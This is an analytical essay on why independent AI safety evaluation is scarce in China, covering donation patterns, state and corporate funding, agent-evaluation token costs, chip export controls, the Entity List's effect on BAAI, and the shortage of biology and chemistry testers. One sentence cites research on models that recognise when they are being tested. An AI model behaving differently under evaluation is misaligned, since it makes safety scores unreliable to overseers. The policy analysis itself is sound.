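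AI safety receives little charitable funding in China partly because donors favour other causes. Health received 37% of Chinese donations in 2023, education 25% and scientific research about 10%. The 2016 Charity Law encourages this pattern because it places charity under the leadership of the Communist Party and favours causes that the state already considers useful. Past corruption scandals have also made people reluctant to give. AI safety could perhaps qualify as science or education, but a donor would have to risk being among the first to fund it.

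Foreign money can't easily fill the gap. Under another law from 2016, a foreign non-profit has to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the police oversee the system. Shawn Shieh of ODI, a British think tank, found that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it from within China. An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, reported only one known group in China doing technical alignment work. The group's founder paid for everything personally and could not work out how to get money from Western non-profits.

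A Chinese evaluator would also have trouble staying independent. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations in 2023 and individuals 22%, while in the United States individuals gave 67% and companies 7%. The evaluator would probably need corporate donors, and the technology companies most interested in its work would be those whose models it tested. American groups have a similar problem when their donors made their money at OpenAI or Anthropic.

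### What the missing non-profits change

Without non-profits, someone who wants to work on AI safety in China has to find a job at a university, a company or a state body. Universities reward publications, and companies need approved products. State bodies work on what the government has already decided is important. ChinaTalk's main concern, like Labenz's, is the loss of ideas that are still unpopular.

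The growth in papers shows that the field can expand without such groups. Fudan University produced early work on models that recognise tests, which was unwelcome to anyone who relied on safety scores. State laboratories can also offer computing power and a route into national standards, which a small charity can't. But universities and laboratories mostly produce research. Both would find it harder to provide a permanent, independent testing service, because universities get few publications from such work and laboratories get little goodwill from the developers they test.

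### Money from the state and from companies

The state probably pays for most Chinese safety research, through universities and bodies such as Shanghai AI Lab, but how much it spends is unclear. EconoTimes reported on 20 October 2026 that general donation figures did not show how much money reached independent researchers, and that figures for AI safety were lacking.

Local governments give AI companies offices, some computing power and access to senior officials. According to Graylin and colleagues, local leaders are judged on four criteria: jobs, growth in business and taxes, innovation, and social stability. Attracting a robot factory could help an official on three of these, while paying for a test of biological risks would help little on any.

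Chinese AI companies have less to spend than their American rivals. 80,000 Hours puts the combined income of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. That limits what a start-up can spend on anything that doesn't bring in customers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are less constrained because they have large businesses outside AI.

### What one agent evaluation costs

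A test of an AI agent uses a lot of computing power because the model usually rereads the whole history of the task at every step. If each step adds *a* tokens to that history, then an agent that takes *n* steps reads

*a* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the cost.

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent takes 150 steps, it will read 2,000 × 150 × 151 / 2 tokens, or about 22.7 million. *Winning the AI race, losing the AI market* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, gives June 2026 prices of $10 per million input tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $0.14 for DeepSeek's low-cost service. At these prices, an evaluation with 40 tasks and five attempts at each would cost as follows.

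| | Tokens read | Claude Fable 5 | DeepSeek's low-cost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.7 million | $227 | $3.17 |
| 200 attempts | 4.5 billion | $45,300 | $634 |

The number of steps and the tokens per step are assumptions. The table also leaves out the text that the model writes, which usually costs more per token. But developers often charge less for text that a model has already read. If Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal price for that text, the whole evaluation would cost about $5,000 instead of $45,300.

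A university could pay even the highest of these figures occasionally and could afford to run the DeepSeek version every week. The cost rises quickly if evaluators test 50 models or let each agent work for thousands of steps, but for a single Chinese model, the tokens would cost far less than the salaries of the people who design the test.

To study a model's internal activity or retrain it to stop refusing, evaluators have to run the model themselves rather than rent access by the token. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The eight A100 chips that Shanghai AI Lab used for most open models in 2025 hold at most 640 gigabytes in total. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would make them fit, but could change the model's behaviour. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, so it would need at least 25 A100s to hold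 its weights at one byte per parameter, and many more for retraining.

### Do American chip controls weaken safety testing?

Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because laboratories short of it are more likely to cut corners.

Chinese AI laboratories are short of computing power. Uren quotes two journalists who toured Chinese laboratories in May 2026 and heard this complaint from "basically every AI researcher". Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He expected Huawei's shortage to last at least three years. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing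 power as China.

But most of the missing tests need little computing power. When Z.ai measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability, it allowed up to six hours for each of 869 attack tasks, or up to 5,214 hours in total. Asking the model 1,000 harmful questions and counting the refusals would have taken a tiny fraction of that time, yet Z.ai's model card gives no refusal rate. Z.ai may have run such a test and kept the result private. Either way, a shortage of chips doesn't explain why customers can't see a refusal rate.

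Comparisons between companies suggest that more computing power does not necessarily lead to better safety scores. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and almost certainly has more computing power than Z.ai, but the AI Safety Index gave both an F for risk assessment and nearly identical overall scores. The American company xAI, which faces no export controls, scored lower than either.

Chip controls could still affect the more demanding tests. A company short of chips has to choose between another week of training and another week of letting testers attack the finished model, and it is more likely to choose training. The controls also take up engineers' time. Graylin and colleagues heard that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones and that developers work hard to adapt their models to them. Some of those engineers could otherwise have worked on safeguards.

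### Where extra chips would go

Most extra chips would probably go towards making models more capable. Liang wanted his for training. Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint (*China also thinks AI could kill us*, 2026) that they were still months or more behind the Americans, and the threat of catastrophe seemed remote to some of them. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint that researchers in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced, and that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society.

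None of this shows what a company would do with more chips. Some would go to testers even if the company's priorities stayed the same. A company that gave 1% of its computing power to safety would double its testing if its supply doubled. But it could also train a more capable model that needed more testing, so its testing capacity might not grow relative to the risk.

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing won't negotiate about safety in good faith, and that the only way to change its position is to combine maximum pressure through export controls with a narrow dialogue. If the controls slow Chinese developers down, they also give evaluators everywhere more time before the next dangerous model.

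The Jamestown Foundation found that the Chinese government supports open-weight models partly as a hedge against the controls. The controls could therefore delay a dangerous Chinese model but also make its developer more likely to publish the weights once the model is ready.

If the United States wanted more safety testing in China, supplying chips to evaluators would make more sense than supplying them to developers. A university that needs a few dozen chips to retrain an open model poses a much smaller risk than a company that wants 200,000. American officials would still have to trust that the chips stayed with the evaluators. ByteDance has promised its own new safety team computing power comparable to that of its model builders. The News International reports this only as a promise, which the company could easily break when a product deadline approaches.

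### The Entity List and BAAI

American restrictions also affect whom Chinese evaluators can work with. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which prohibits organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with listed bodies or transferring technology to them. The US government usually justifies a listing by citing ties to a foreign military.

Cutting off BAAI matters because it is part of CnAISDA and has worked with Singapore on testing. Elmgren and colleagues note that the list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but say its exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI and expect it to discourage cooperation.

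The uncertainty matters because evaluators cooperate by exchanging technical details. An American researcher could probably discuss a published paper with someone from BAAI at a conference. Sending BAAI unpublished test software or helping it set up a hacking evaluation looks much more like a technology transfer, and a cautious university lawyer might advise against both. Elmgren and colleagues gave no example of a project that the listing had stopped, so the size of the effect is unknown. Cancelled projects rarely leave a public record, and many others would never have been proposed.

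In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues most often heard requests to remove Chinese organizations from American sanctions and export-control lists, which people there presented as an easy way for the United States to show goodwill. Most of the interest was commercial, with Alibaba and Tencent lobbying against their own designations. BAAI has a different case because it can point to safety work that would also benefit Americans, but the US government would have to weigh that against whatever military ties led to the listing.

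After Kimi K3 came out, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that new Entity List designations were "on the table" for Chinese developers accused of copying American models, according to Uren. Listing a company such as Moonshot might make it less willing to help foreign evaluators, who had to limit their joint test of K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The evaluators could still download K3's public weights.

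### Testers who know biology and chemistry

China has many biologists and chemists, but few appear to work on testing AI models, and more chips or computer scientists cannot make up for that shortage. Graylin and colleagues found that developers and regulators paid little attention to misuse involving weapons of mass destruction.

Computer scientists led much of the early work. Concordia AI described a 2024 Shanghai AI Lab benchmark whose many categories included biological and chemical harm, and a chemical misuse test from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China. The expert baseline that Shanghai AI Lab later used for the WMDP benchmark came from only two people.

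Uplift studies would give better evidence, but they need many participants. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a difficult but harmless laboratory task using only the internet, and 30% could complete it with a model's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 124 people, half in each group. Each participant would need bench space, materials and supervision by someone who could recognise a dangerous mistake. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 15%, would take nearly 1,400 people.

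Official interest is growing. Concordia AI reported that a Chinese white paper includes a warning about AI combined with chemicals that have civilian and military uses, though it doesn't cover AI's role in biological or nuclear weapons. If the government funded research on these risks, it could recruit scientists from universities and public health institutes much faster than a charity could. It would have to offer them more than a short project, because biologists who spend two years testing AI models in secret will have few papers to show when applying for their next job.
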